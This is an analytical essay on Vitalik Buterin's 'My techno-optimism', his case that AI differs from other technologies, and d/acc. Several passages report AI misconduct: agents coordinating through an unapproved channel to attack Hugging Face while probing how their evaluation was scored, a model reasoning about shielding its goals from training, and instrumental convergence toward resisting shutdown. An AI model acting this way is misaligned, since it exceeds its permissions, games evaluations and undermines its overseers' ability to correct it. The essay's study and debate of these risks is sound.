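# Vitalik Buterin's argument in "My techno-optimism" that AI differs from other technologies

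## The debate over technology that the essay joined

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer who co-founded Ethereum at 19. Ethereum is the second most valuable blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly with no central operator. Buterin's influence has spread well beyond cryptocurrency, and Fortune (2023) described him as a writer of "important treatises on technology and the future".

On 27 November 2023, Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, an essay of about 10,000 words. He defends technology in general but makes an exception of AI, which he regards as a new kind of mind. In the opening paragraph, he connects the essay to two disputes from the previous two months, one over Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and one that had just shaken OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

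Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Accelerationism is the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible, and "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is an online movement that promotes it. Buterin's alternative, which he called d/acc, is to speed up technologies that favour defence, decentralization and democracy, and to be selective about the rest.

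### Andreessen's manifesto and e/acc

Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted his manifesto on 16 October 2023. It runs to about 5,200 words, mostly one-line declarations of belief. Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. As evidence, he pairs problems with technologies that addressed them: starvation with the Green Revolution, cold with indoor heating, and pandemics with vaccines. He attributes this process to the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the British philosopher Nick Land. In his account, innovation lowers prices, lower prices free up purchasing power, and the new demand pays for further innovation, with no natural end.

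Andreessen treats AI like other technologies, except that he expects more from it. He calls it a "universal problem solver" and reasons that it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He concludes that slowing AI down leads to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". The argument holds only if AI does not cause comparable deaths itself, and Andreessen does not examine whether it might. He lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign of demoralization, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He comes closest to giving a reason for confidence when he asserts that "all the machines work for us" and that human beings are "the apex predator", which Buterin doubts in the case of AI.

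The manifesto gave a famous backer to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that had begun almost as a joke. The pseudonymous account Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and other users replied by asking what it was. The account turned out to belong to Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist. In DT Next's *The Automation Race*, a reporter recalled dismissing the movement as a fringe novelty until Andreessen began to appear in its online discussions and added "e/acc" to his profile. Beff Jezos and a second e/acc account, Bayeslord, are the first two names in the manifesto's list of "patron saints".

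The movement's own theory is stranger than Andreessen's and starts from thermodynamics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement by its founders in the Beff Jezos newsletter, argues that matter under a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, as life and intelligence do. The founders describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too. They then cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members, so more variety means faster adaptation. They conclude that regulation slows civilization down by reducing variety, and that the best thing to do with a new technology is to let the market find uses for it.

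This argument has at least two gaps. First, Fisher's theorem concerns populations under natural selection, where fitness means reproductive success, and applying it to firms and regulators is an analogy. Even if the analogy holds, it does not guarantee that the winners will be good for people. Second, even if physics favours an outcome, it does not follow that anyone ought to help bring it about. A reader made this second point in a comment beneath the post, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that the patient's nutrients return to the soil.

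The founders more or less accept the first consequence. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Andreessen, by contrast, says that the techno-capital machine may be the most pro-human thing there is. So two people with "e/acc" in their profiles in 2023 could disagree about whether it mattered that humans come out on top. Nadia Asparouhova, a writer who has followed the movement, told Marketplace that it is less a coherent ideology than an umbrella term for several smaller subcultures, and this seems right.

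### The AI safety camp and the crisis at OpenAI

The accelerationists' opponents were the AI safety camp, who hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that preventing this should take priority. Accelerationists call them "doomers" or "decels". Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, though the two groups are not identical. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, effective altruists and accelerationists differ mainly in how large they think the existential risk from AI is. Verdon put the chance of such a catastrophe at "zero or near zero". People in the safety camp think it is high enough to act on, but they disagree about what to do. Some research alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems pursue what people want, while others want development to pause.

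OpenAI combined both outlooks. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 they restructured it so that it could raise capital, but left the non-profit's board in control. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. In a statement published the same day, the board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Employees threatened to resign en masse. Altman had his job back within five days.

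The board would not explain why it had dismissed Altman, so other people offered explanations. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reported accelerationists' reactions that first weekend. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and shared a thread whose author told "doomer people" that they had taken their shot with a "ridiculous stunt". The Beff Jezos account advised its readers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Ten days after the dismissal, Unchained presented Buterin's essay as a response to this rift between effective altruists and accelerationists.

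Evidence that came out later supports that reading only in part. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This finding should be treated with some caution, because WilmerHale's client was a committee of the new board, which had an interest in ending the matter quietly. But the people who removed Altman have since said much the same in court. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the former director Helen Toner cited a pattern of behaviour concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance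 of board oversight". Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

Safety was also an indirect concern. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified to growing doubts about whether the board had any meaningful oversight of OpenAI's for-profit arm at a time when, as Piedmont Exedra quoted her, the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Buterin wrote only that the dispute "involved many discussions" about the dangers of superintelligence and about whether OpenAI was moving too fast, which was true regardless of why the board acted.

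### Three views of technology

Buterin uses three pictures to place himself in this debate. The anti-technology view puts safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while the accelerationist view puts dangers behind us and utopia ahead. His own view also puts dangers behind us, but it has several paths ahead, "some good, some bad".

The pictures lead to different advice. If safety lies behind humanity, it should stop or turn back, whereas if only good things lie ahead, only speed matters. Buterin writes that "not just magnitude but also direction matters." In his view, standing still is also dangerous, because disease and poverty lie behind humanity, but going faster does not help on a bad path.

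The caption for the accelerationists is a little unfair to Andreessen, who says outright that he expects neither utopia nor apocalypse. He could accept a picture with several paths in it, but he would reject the idea that anyone needs to choose among them, since he thinks market competition does this better than any planner. Buterin wants "active human intention" to guide the choice. This is their real disagreement about technology in general, and it doesn't depend on AI.

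The AI safety camp does not fit neatly into the first picture either. A person can welcome vaccines, cheap solar power and the internet and still believe that the path to superintelligence ends very badly. Buterin thanks two such people for feedback. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype and became a major funder of work on existential risk. Nate Soares has led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. Buterin also thanks Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Eli Dourado, an economist who campaigns for faster growth. These four may not have agreed with the result, but Buterin had heard from both camps before he published.

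Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, considered the combination the essay's chief merit. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, published two days after the essay, Nielsen (2023) praised it for not being "a totalizing vision". He wrote that such visions attract people as simple models but tend to work horribly in practice, and he counted e/acc among them.

### The case for technology in general

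Buterin treats AI as an exception to the rule that technology is beneficial, and he spends the first part of the essay defending that rule. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy since 1900 from the statistics site Our World in Data. It covers eight countries, including Japan, India, Russia and the United States, along with Africa as a whole. Buterin points out that the century's catastrophes are visible on the chart, including the two world wars and, less obviously, the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. But the gains from better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure far outweigh these losses, in rich and poor regions alike.

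The chart is a strong answer to people who think modern technology has done more harm than good, but a weaker guide to rare disasters. Life expectancy here is calculated from each year's death rates, so the line falls during a war and rises again once the killing stops. The chart does not show a nuclear war that nearly happened, and every dip on it is followed by a recovery because there were survivors.

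Buterin argues that because the gains from technology are so large, "the costs of even a decade of delay are incredibly high". He had run polls that month on three platforms, asking whether people would prefer a monopoly over a technology too dangerous to set free or a ten-year delay. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay, whoever would hold the monopoly. The result surprised him and made him worry that many people had forgotten what they would be giving up. He suggests that if biotechnology advances as much over the next 75 years as computers did over the last 75, ending ageing and disease may come to look less utopian than it does now. He also thinks it is hard to slow one sector without slowing others, because they are so interconnected.

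Buterin also points out that thinkers have predicted since 1798 that a growing population would exhaust the Earth's resources, and that they have repeatedly been wrong. The 1970s version of the idea, the "limits to growth" thesis, helped inspire China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilizations in India. He therefore starts out "very uneasy" about any argument for slowing technology down, and says he makes his own exceptions "with a heavy heart". An accelerationist could agree with nearly all of this. By starting from this position, Buterin accepts a heavy burden of proof when he turns to AI.

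Buterin calls climate change a major exception to the general improvement. He cites estimates that it could cut the GDP of the poorest countries by 25% in the worst case and cause a hundred million excess deaths by the end of the century, though it would come nowhere near causing human extinction. He is still hopeful, partly because solar power is at last becoming cheap and partly because earlier environmental problems have become less severe. London's air was badly polluted during the Great Smog of 1952 and had been even dirtier in the late 19th century, but it has improved enormously since. On visits to China, he saw smog in 2014 bad enough to take an estimated five years off people's lives, but by 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. Acid rain has eased, and the ozone layer is recovering.

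Buterin concludes from these cases that one generation of technology, which he calls version N, often creates a problem that the next, version N+1, repairs. He adds that this does not happen automatically. The ozone layer recovered because governments acted through the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved because decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and states to fund the research. Buterin uses Andreessen's own phrase to disagree with him, writing that no "techno-capital machine" would have done it alone.

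The ozone case supports a stronger conclusion than the one Buterin states. The Montreal Protocol worked by phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so the fix was partly a ban on the older technology. Nielsen makes the general point that progress sometimes means giving up a technology, and lists asbestos, leaded fuel and DDT alongside CFCs. He thinks humans are "actually quite good" at this, even when a profitable industry stands in the way. These examples are evidence against the claim that technology cannot be stopped.

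All of these repairs also came after the damage. Londoners breathed foul air for generations before it cleared. The rule about version N+1 holds for harms that leave people alive and able to respond, and Buterin fears that superintelligence could kill people or leave them unable to respond.

Buterin's last general claim is that the formula "maximize profit" will not lead to good directions by itself. Andreessen, by contrast, argues that innovation in a market is philanthropic by nature, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, while the other 98% goes to society. But the figure can also support Buterin. If an inventor's profit reflects so small a part of what society gains, then profit is a poor signal of which inventions society most needs. The figure also leaves out harm to third parties, such as smog, for which the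 polluter never pays.

Nielsen notes that Buterin never specifies what changes to the market would steer investment better, and calls this a key problem that the essay leaves open. Nielsen himself points to a price on carbon and to the theory of public goods. Public goods benefit everyone, whether or not they pay, so private firms produce too little of them. Nielsen observes that safety and security are often public goods.

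## Buterin's argument that AI is a new kind of mind

Buterin is optimistic about technology in general because inventions have a long record of turning out well. He argues that this record is a much weaker guide to AI than to other technologies, because AI may not belong in the same category.

### The reference-class argument

Buterin writes that many dismissals of AI risk treat AI as "just another technology", in the same group as the printing press, the wheel, guns, aeroplanes, contraception and social media. All of these upset the existing order and had their opponents, but in Buterin's view the pessimists were wrong every time. Anyone who puts AI in this group will expect the pessimists to be wrong about it too.

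Buterin also describes AI as "a new type of mind" whose intelligence is growing fast, and he sees "a serious chance" that it will overtake people's mental abilities and become "the new apex species on the planet". His argument depends more on how few past events fit this description than on the phrase "apex species", which FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin* (2023) put in its headline. The examples he suggests are humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single-celled life, and the origin of life itself. He adds the Industrial Revolution as a possible case, because machines then overtook people in physical strength. With so few precedents, he writes, "it feels like we are walking on much less well-trodden ground".

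Buterin restated the argument in 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He put it in terms of reference classes, the groups of past cases people use to predict how a new thing will turn out. He said AI might continue a 500-year run of inventions that angered some people but plainly turned out to be good. Or it might belong to a much rarer trend, in which a species replaces others that are less intelligent or less powerful, often in ways that are "very unkind" to them. He summed up the choice as "is AI the next big tool or is AI the alternative to man?" The host, Rob Wiblin, said it could plausibly be both, and Buterin agreed.

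This is a good reason to be less confident that AI will be safe. If nobody knows which group AI belongs to, the success of the printing press is poor evidence of its safety. The argument does not show that AI will displace people, and Buterin claims only that it might.

Buterin still has not settled the question. In July 2026 he wrote on X that he was not certain which view would win out, according to *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay from late November, Buterin (2026) again described two schools of thought. One expects AI to be "only" as big as the Industrial Revolution or the internet, while the other thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. He had "medium confidence" in his own views on the subject and called anyone with more than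 that "totally crazy".

### Extinction

Buterin thinks that AI could do more harm than the worst case of climate change, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. He expects that pockets of civilization would survive those disasters and rebuild. Unlike a virus, a superintelligent AI that turned against people could search for survivors. Buterin argues that it might leave nobody alive, even on Mars, in which case nobody could develop later technology to fix the problem.

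Buterin uses instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, to explain why an AI might turn against people. Whatever its goal, a superintelligence will usually do better with more resources and some protection against being switched off. The Earth contains a lot of resources, and people might switch the AI off, so it could turn against them without hating them. Engineers could try to give it the goal of protecting people, but Buterin thinks nobody knows how to do this in a way that would hold up in unexpected situations.

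Buterin cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and reports that on average they saw a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everyone. A news report on the essay, *Vitalik Buterin Warns of AI Apocalypse*, misreported this probability as the share of researchers who were worried. Buterin's own summary is also slightly inaccurate, because the questions covered extinction as well as permanent and severe disempowerment (humans surviving but losing control over what happens to them).

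The range comes from two differently worded questions. The median answer was 5% for a catastrophe caused by future AI advances in general, and 10% for one caused by a failure to control advanced AI. This is odd, because the first category includes the second, so the second cannot be more likely. Different researchers answered each question, which may explain the gap, but the gap suggests that the answers were rough. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

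Buterin's estimates of the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction have ranged from about 8% to 12%. In 2023 he put it at around 10%. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that it was "maybe 9%, maybe 8%", mainly because AI seemed to have improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before. He suggested that the earlier jump came from companies discovering that it was worth spending vastly more on training, which they could discover only once. He also saw some signs that companies were being more careful, though he was not convinced that this had slowed them down. By August 2025, in a debate with the AI safety advocate Liron Shapira, his figure was 12%. Later progress has weakened his main reason for the lower 2024 estimate. Buterin wrote in November 2026 that AI meant chatbots in 2024 and was proving the Riemann hypothesis two years later.

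None of these numbers should carry much weight. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, says that experts have little empirical evidence on catastrophic risk from AI, so they rely on their best guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance at 10–20% and says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Another researcher in the same article, Roman Yampolskiy, says 99.99%. The difference between Buterin's 8% and his 12% means very little when experts disagree this widely.

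But the rough size of the estimate affects what to do. Wiblin, whose own figure was about 10%, called it "almost a maximally inconvenient probability". He thought a risk of one in 10,000 would justify going ahead at full speed and a risk of one in two would make doing so crazy, but he was unsure about anything between 1% and 10%. Buterin compared this to COVID-19, which he thought was so hard to handle politically because it was only moderately deadly. If it had killed 45% of the people who caught it, he said, everyone would have agreed to close everything down early in 2020.

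### Survival as pets

Buterin then asks whether people would want to live alongside a superintelligence that let them live. He asked around for any depiction, fictional or otherwise, of such a future that people would want. One answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which humans live long, comfortable lives in a rich interstellar civilization they share with superintelligent AIs called Minds. Buterin objects that the Minds seem to be "completely in charge", while the humans in the stories act as their pawns. He quotes the writer Gavin Leech, who observes that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed".

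Nielsen notes in an aside that fiction is weak evidence here, because what makes a good story often differs from what is true. The shortage of appealing stories about superintelligence may therefore reflect what novelists can write rather than what is possible. Nielsen also doubts that the loss of control would be new, since organizations and economic systems already exert control over people. He gives the example of someone who justifies building powerful AI by saying that China might otherwise do it first. In his view, that person has already given up a lot of their agency to something larger than any human being.

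The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives Buterin's worry a firmer basis. He writes in the republican tradition of political philosophy, which holds that people are free only if no superior could interfere with them at will. By this standard, a slave with a kind master is unfree, and so is a well-treated pet. People who depended on the goodwill of superintelligent machines would also be unfree, even if that goodwill never ran out. Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly would not make becoming its pet any more attractive. Readers who care mainly about comfort and long life may not accept this, and Leech himself suspects that only a minority of people need to be needed so strongly that they would give up those benefits.

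Buterin also argues that people could not simply stay in command of AI. He expects civilizations that let the machines decide to outperform those that "stubbornly insist on control", because a human in command would be far less intelligent than the machine and would know less. The machines might also take control themselves. Buterin asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. His instinct is "a strong yes" on whether the slave, given enough time to talk, could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. He concludes that humans becoming pets is "an attractor that is very hard to escape", meaning a state towards which many different paths lead.

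The story of the child shows that a legal right to command may give little control over someone much cleverer. But it assumes that an AI would want to be free, as any adult in that position would. The argument from competition does not depend on this assumption, because people could hand over one decision after another for their own advantage even if no machine ever wanted power.

Nielsen's objection concerns competition. Chess computers are vastly better than humans, and chess is very competitive, yet humans still control it and the computers "show no signs of taking over the world championship". He thinks Buterin's argument has some truth in it but applies more narrowly than it seems to. Chess has probably stayed human because its organizers keep computers out of human tournaments and spectators want to watch people play. Nobody enforces such a rule on armies and companies, and a general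 usually cares more about winning than about who planned the battle. So the chess example limits Buterin's argument to contests that nobody can police and in which only the result counts, though these include some of the most important ones.

### Rule by a few

The title of the essay's next part, "The sky is near, the emperor is everywhere", reverses a Chinese saying about how far away the emperor is. Buterin argues that distance once limited central power, and that modern transport weakened this limit and helped produce the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. Attention remained a limit, since a government needs people to watch the population. AI could remove that limit by interpreting whatever surveillance collects. Authoritarian governments already let protests go ahead and quietly pursue the participants afterwards. OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees,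 and Buterin fears that similar technology would let "a 500-person political elite, or even a 5-person board" keep an iron grip on a whole country.

Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. If armies consist of robots, Buterin writes, "this check disappears completely". He imagines a dictator who gets drunk at 10 p.m., gets angry at people on Twitter at 11 and has a robotic invasion fleet attacking a neighbouring country before midnight. Nielsen admitted that he had largely missed this point. He noted that starting a war has always required some political legitimacy, especially when the war goes on for months or years.

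Nielsen was more puzzled about surveillance. Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about people than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about East Germans, yet they are nothing like the Stasi. He wondered why they aren't a lot worse. The usual answers are that companies cannot imprison anyone and that customers can leave, but he found both largely unconvincing. The companies' example at least shows that the ability to watch everyone does not lead to tyranny by itself, though a government with robot police could also coerce people.

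A dictator's robots would be dangerous even if AI were not a mind, because the danger is that they would do exactly as they were told. Extinction and survival as pets, by contrast, both involve AI that has escaped human control. Someone who is sure that AI will only ever be a tool can therefore reject the comparison with new species and still accept this part of the essay. Buterin's own precedent for the danger is modern transport, which is an ordinary technology.

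Buterin's November 2026 essay makes the record of ordinary inventions look more mixed. He writes that people outside Europe learned in the 19th century what it meant to lack industry when their opponents had it. If AI turns out to be "only" another industrial revolution, he thinks it is natural to want all of humanity to share in it. Otherwise a small group of people in one country could decide who will be a second-class citizen. So even if earlier inventions were good for humanity as a whole, classing AI with them does not make it safe for everyone.

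### Whether a cleverer mind would displace people

Buterin's comparison of AI with new species needs more support than he gives it, because the few events he groups with AI differ from one another. Multicellular life surpassed single-celled organisms in complexity, but single-celled organisms are still everywhere. Monkeys have survived too, although many of them now live or die by human decisions. Only the rise of humans involved one mind overtaking others. The Industrial Revolution is the closest match to AI in one respect, because people built the machines, and people stayed in charge. If it belongs in the group, it counts against the fear of displacement.

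AI also has a different origin from humans and the species they displaced, which evolved by natural selection. Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces at the expense of its rivals. People build AI systems and choose which to keep, and they have good reason to prefer useful and obedient ones. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, argues on similar grounds that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves. An intelligent AI would not necessarily want to rule, and one that did would still need the means, such as control of weapons, money or factories.

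The main reply to this is instrumental convergence. An AI with no built-in desire to survive might still protect itself because it could not finish its task otherwise. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the subject, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that with anything like current methods the expected outcome is human extinction. Buterin uses part of this reasoning but gives extinction a much lower probability.

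One reason for the difference may be Buterin's own caution. He calls extinction by AI "a speculative hypothesis" and says that everyone should be wary of such hypotheses when they involve "complex multi-step stories". These stories can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only about 8%. But this calculation assumes a single route to catastrophe, and the total risk is higher if there are several. Buterin thinks the arguments that AI could cause extinction deserve at least some worry because they have survived over a decade of scrutiny.

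### AI agents in 2026

Speaking about AI in 2024, Buterin told 80,000 Hours that "so far it has absolutely been a tool". He based his argument that AI is a new kind of mind on the trend, as AI kept passing tests that people had proposed as marks of human uniqueness. He thought it had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. But those tests measure ability, and a system could pass all of them while doing only what people asked of it.

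The evidence from 2026 concerns what AI systems do without being asked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July incident at OpenAI in which agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. They coordinated the attack through a message board that nobody had approved. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together on goals that none could have achieved alone.

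It is hard to call these agents mere tools, because they pursued aims that their developer had not given them and harmed an outside company as a result. But METR, an independent evaluator, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation they were taking. That narrow aim came from the task itself, so it is not evidence of a lasting wish to gain power over people.

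The other finding comes from the safety lab Apollo Research. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that a Chinese model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape future models. It appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to stop training from correcting those goals, though they did not find a model doing so.

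Both findings make it less reassuring that people choose which AI systems to keep, because developers can select for good results and still get systems with aims they never intended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of the model's efforts to work out what would earn it reward during training, and OpenAI's agents were also preoccupied with their scores.

Advocates read more into the incidents. In an update to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe agents that "anointed leaders" and acquired resources, and quote the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of successive secret AI "civilizations". This language makes the agents sound more like a rival species than METR's finding about their motive does. Axios reported in September that experts generally agree that today's chatbots are not plotting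 to end the world, and cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The safety report came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face, but breaking into one company's systems is still far from taking control from humanity.

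## Where Buterin parts from accelerationists, and how they answered

Accelerationists can advise speeding up every technology because new technologies have done more good than harm on average. That advice fails if AI is an exception. A technology that could kill everyone might do more harm than all the others do good, so people have to choose which technologies to speed up. Buterin still wants to accelerate, and Unchained quoted him as calling d/acc a "subspecies of e/acc", but more selective and intentional.

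### What the "d" stands for

Buterin gives the "d" in "d/acc" four main meanings. Defence, decentralization and democracy are the aims, and "differential" refers to the method, which is to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

Buterin sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them. He defines an attack broadly, as acting against other people's interests in a way they feel they must react to. He also prefers defences that work without a large central authority. His model is Switzerland, which is hard to invade but easy to trade with. He thinks it comes close to a classical liberal's ideal of government.

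Buterin links defence to democracy partly because of a failed experiment. He was advising Gitcoin Grants, a programme in which many small donors help decide how to divide a pot of money. Some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked, so he proposed letting people pay $1 to reduce a project's funding. As Nielsen quotes him, "lots of people hated it." Buterin concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good work, which is why even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about harm to a board. If technology prevents more of that harm, groups have less need for a board.

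Strong defences don't guarantee freedom, since castles protected feudal lords well. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, the Chinese translation of his follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) says he wants the defence of democratic Switzerland, not that of lords and castles. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people historically lived in something close to anarchy. So a technology that protects people only by making them depend on a powerful protector wouldn't be the kind of defence he wants.

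Buterin divides defence into four fields:

- **Physical.** Homes and villages could have their own solar power. Buterin argues that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, not from blast and radiation, so local supplies of power and food would save many lives.
- **Biological.** Cleaner indoor air slows the spread of airborne disease, whether the germ is natural or engineered.
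- **Cyber.** Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Bitcoinist reported that Buterin counts it among the technologies that could stop an AI from hijacking computers.
- **Information.** Community Notes lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note only when people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, so no central office decides what is true.

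Many technologies are harder to classify. Buterin admits this and contrasts nuclear weapons, which favour attack, with nuclear power, which he considers neutral. Nielsen thinks the problem is worse, because countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. He also considers the rule that a technology is offensive if one group can use it to kill another, which would wrongly make vaccines offensive because a group could kill people by withholding them. The test of whether a technology favours attack or defence works best for things like clean air, which give an attacker almost nothing. It gives little guidance on AI, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders.

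Buterin argues that d/acc would still be a good approach if most fears about AI proved mistaken. This is plausible, because pandemics, hackers and invading armies are dangerous without superintelligence. A critic who refuted his whole argument about AI would still have to explain why cleaner air and safer software do not deserve priority. Refuting it would, however, remove Buterin's main reason for special caution about AI, which is what accelerationists object to most.

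Buterin also thinks d/acc gives developers something to do. He says the AI safety movement's message to them is mostly to stop, while e/acc's is "you're already a hero just the way you are". Under d/acc, they would be encouraged to build profitable things but choose them more carefully. Nielsen doubts that this is compelling enough, because it appeals to people's values while the market still rewards safety too little. He notes that the makers of the COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

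According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First set up a programme for defensive acceleration inspired by Buterin's essay. The incubator paid founders a stipend for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

### Why Buterin doubts polytheistic AI

Many accelerationists agree that one all-powerful AI would be dangerous. They prefer polytheistic AI, in which many different parties control AIs of similar strength so that none can dominate. Buterin described a version in which every country, and possibly every company and person, has an AI. He said that this is clearly better than a single AI under any political theory based on human history so far, but he doubts that the balance would last.

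Buterin's doubts that AIs would stay in balance come partly from Ethereum, whose developers have worked hard to stop any one program from running most of the network. A bug in such a program could endanger the whole system. Coinlive reported that the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%. Buterin credits this to deliberate, coordinated effort rather than the market. He expects superintelligent AIs to be harder to keep in balance, because the strongest could use its abilities to improve itself and pull ahead. Once AIs are more powerful than humans, he writes, "there is no force that can push things back into balance." Nielsen thinks this is likely true, because one winner so often takes most of the business in information markets.

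Whether a small lead becomes a large one depends on how an AI's growth rate changes with its capability. If two AIs have capabilities of 1 and 0.9 and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the first stays 1.11 times as capable as the second. But a more capable AI may be disproportionately better at improving itself. If each AI instead grows at a rate equal to the square of its capability, then at time t the first has reached 1/(1 − t) and the second 0.9/(1 − 0.9t).

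| Time | Larger AI | Smaller AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.74 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.26 | 12.1 |

The lead hardly changes for the first half of the period and then becomes overwhelming. The formula makes the larger AI infinite at time 1, so no real system could follow it to the end. In Buterin's worst case, which is even more sudden, one developer finds a "magic leap", such as a much better algorithm or a hundredfold increase in computing power, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

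Growth could also favour the follower. If each AI grows at a rate equal to the square root of its size, the ratio falls from 1.11 to about 1.02 by time 10. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects something closer to this, arguing that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and that the leading developers are close together. He therefore thinks a world of competing AIs is more likely than one dominated by a single AI. But such a world could still contain only a few AIs, far short of one for every person. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* distinguishes this "AI-oligopoly" from a world with almost infinitely many AIs.

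If the leading developers are as close together as Millidge thinks, a monopoly is harder to establish, but the balance may not be stable. In the table's example, the smaller AI reaches every level of capability 0.11 units of time after the larger one, yet the ratio between their capabilities climbs past 12. Real developers could likewise stay three months apart while the difference in ability grew, if the leaders achieved more and more in three months.

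Despite his doubts, Buterin favours broader access to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reported this position in December 2026, during his dispute with the writer Scott Alexander. It is consistent with what he learned from Ethereum, where power became less concentrated only because people kept working at it.

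### Approval from both camps

In 2024 Wiblin said he believed the essay was the only thing ever to have been "positively retweeted" by both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns of extinction by AI. Andreessen's approval is surprising because Buterin rejects a central assumption of Andreessen's manifesto, that AI is like other technologies.

Buterin's explanation was that he took seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will create a totalitarian world government, which is many other people's greatest fear. A simple answer to the danger of extinction is to put one powerful organization in charge of AI, but people who fear tyranny would see that as a catastrophe. Wiblin similarly suspected that people who argue about whether AI will go rogue often really disagree about how far to trust authority. He traced his own trust to growing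 up in Australia with a fairly benevolent government, and Buterin replied that he was "from Mother Russia".

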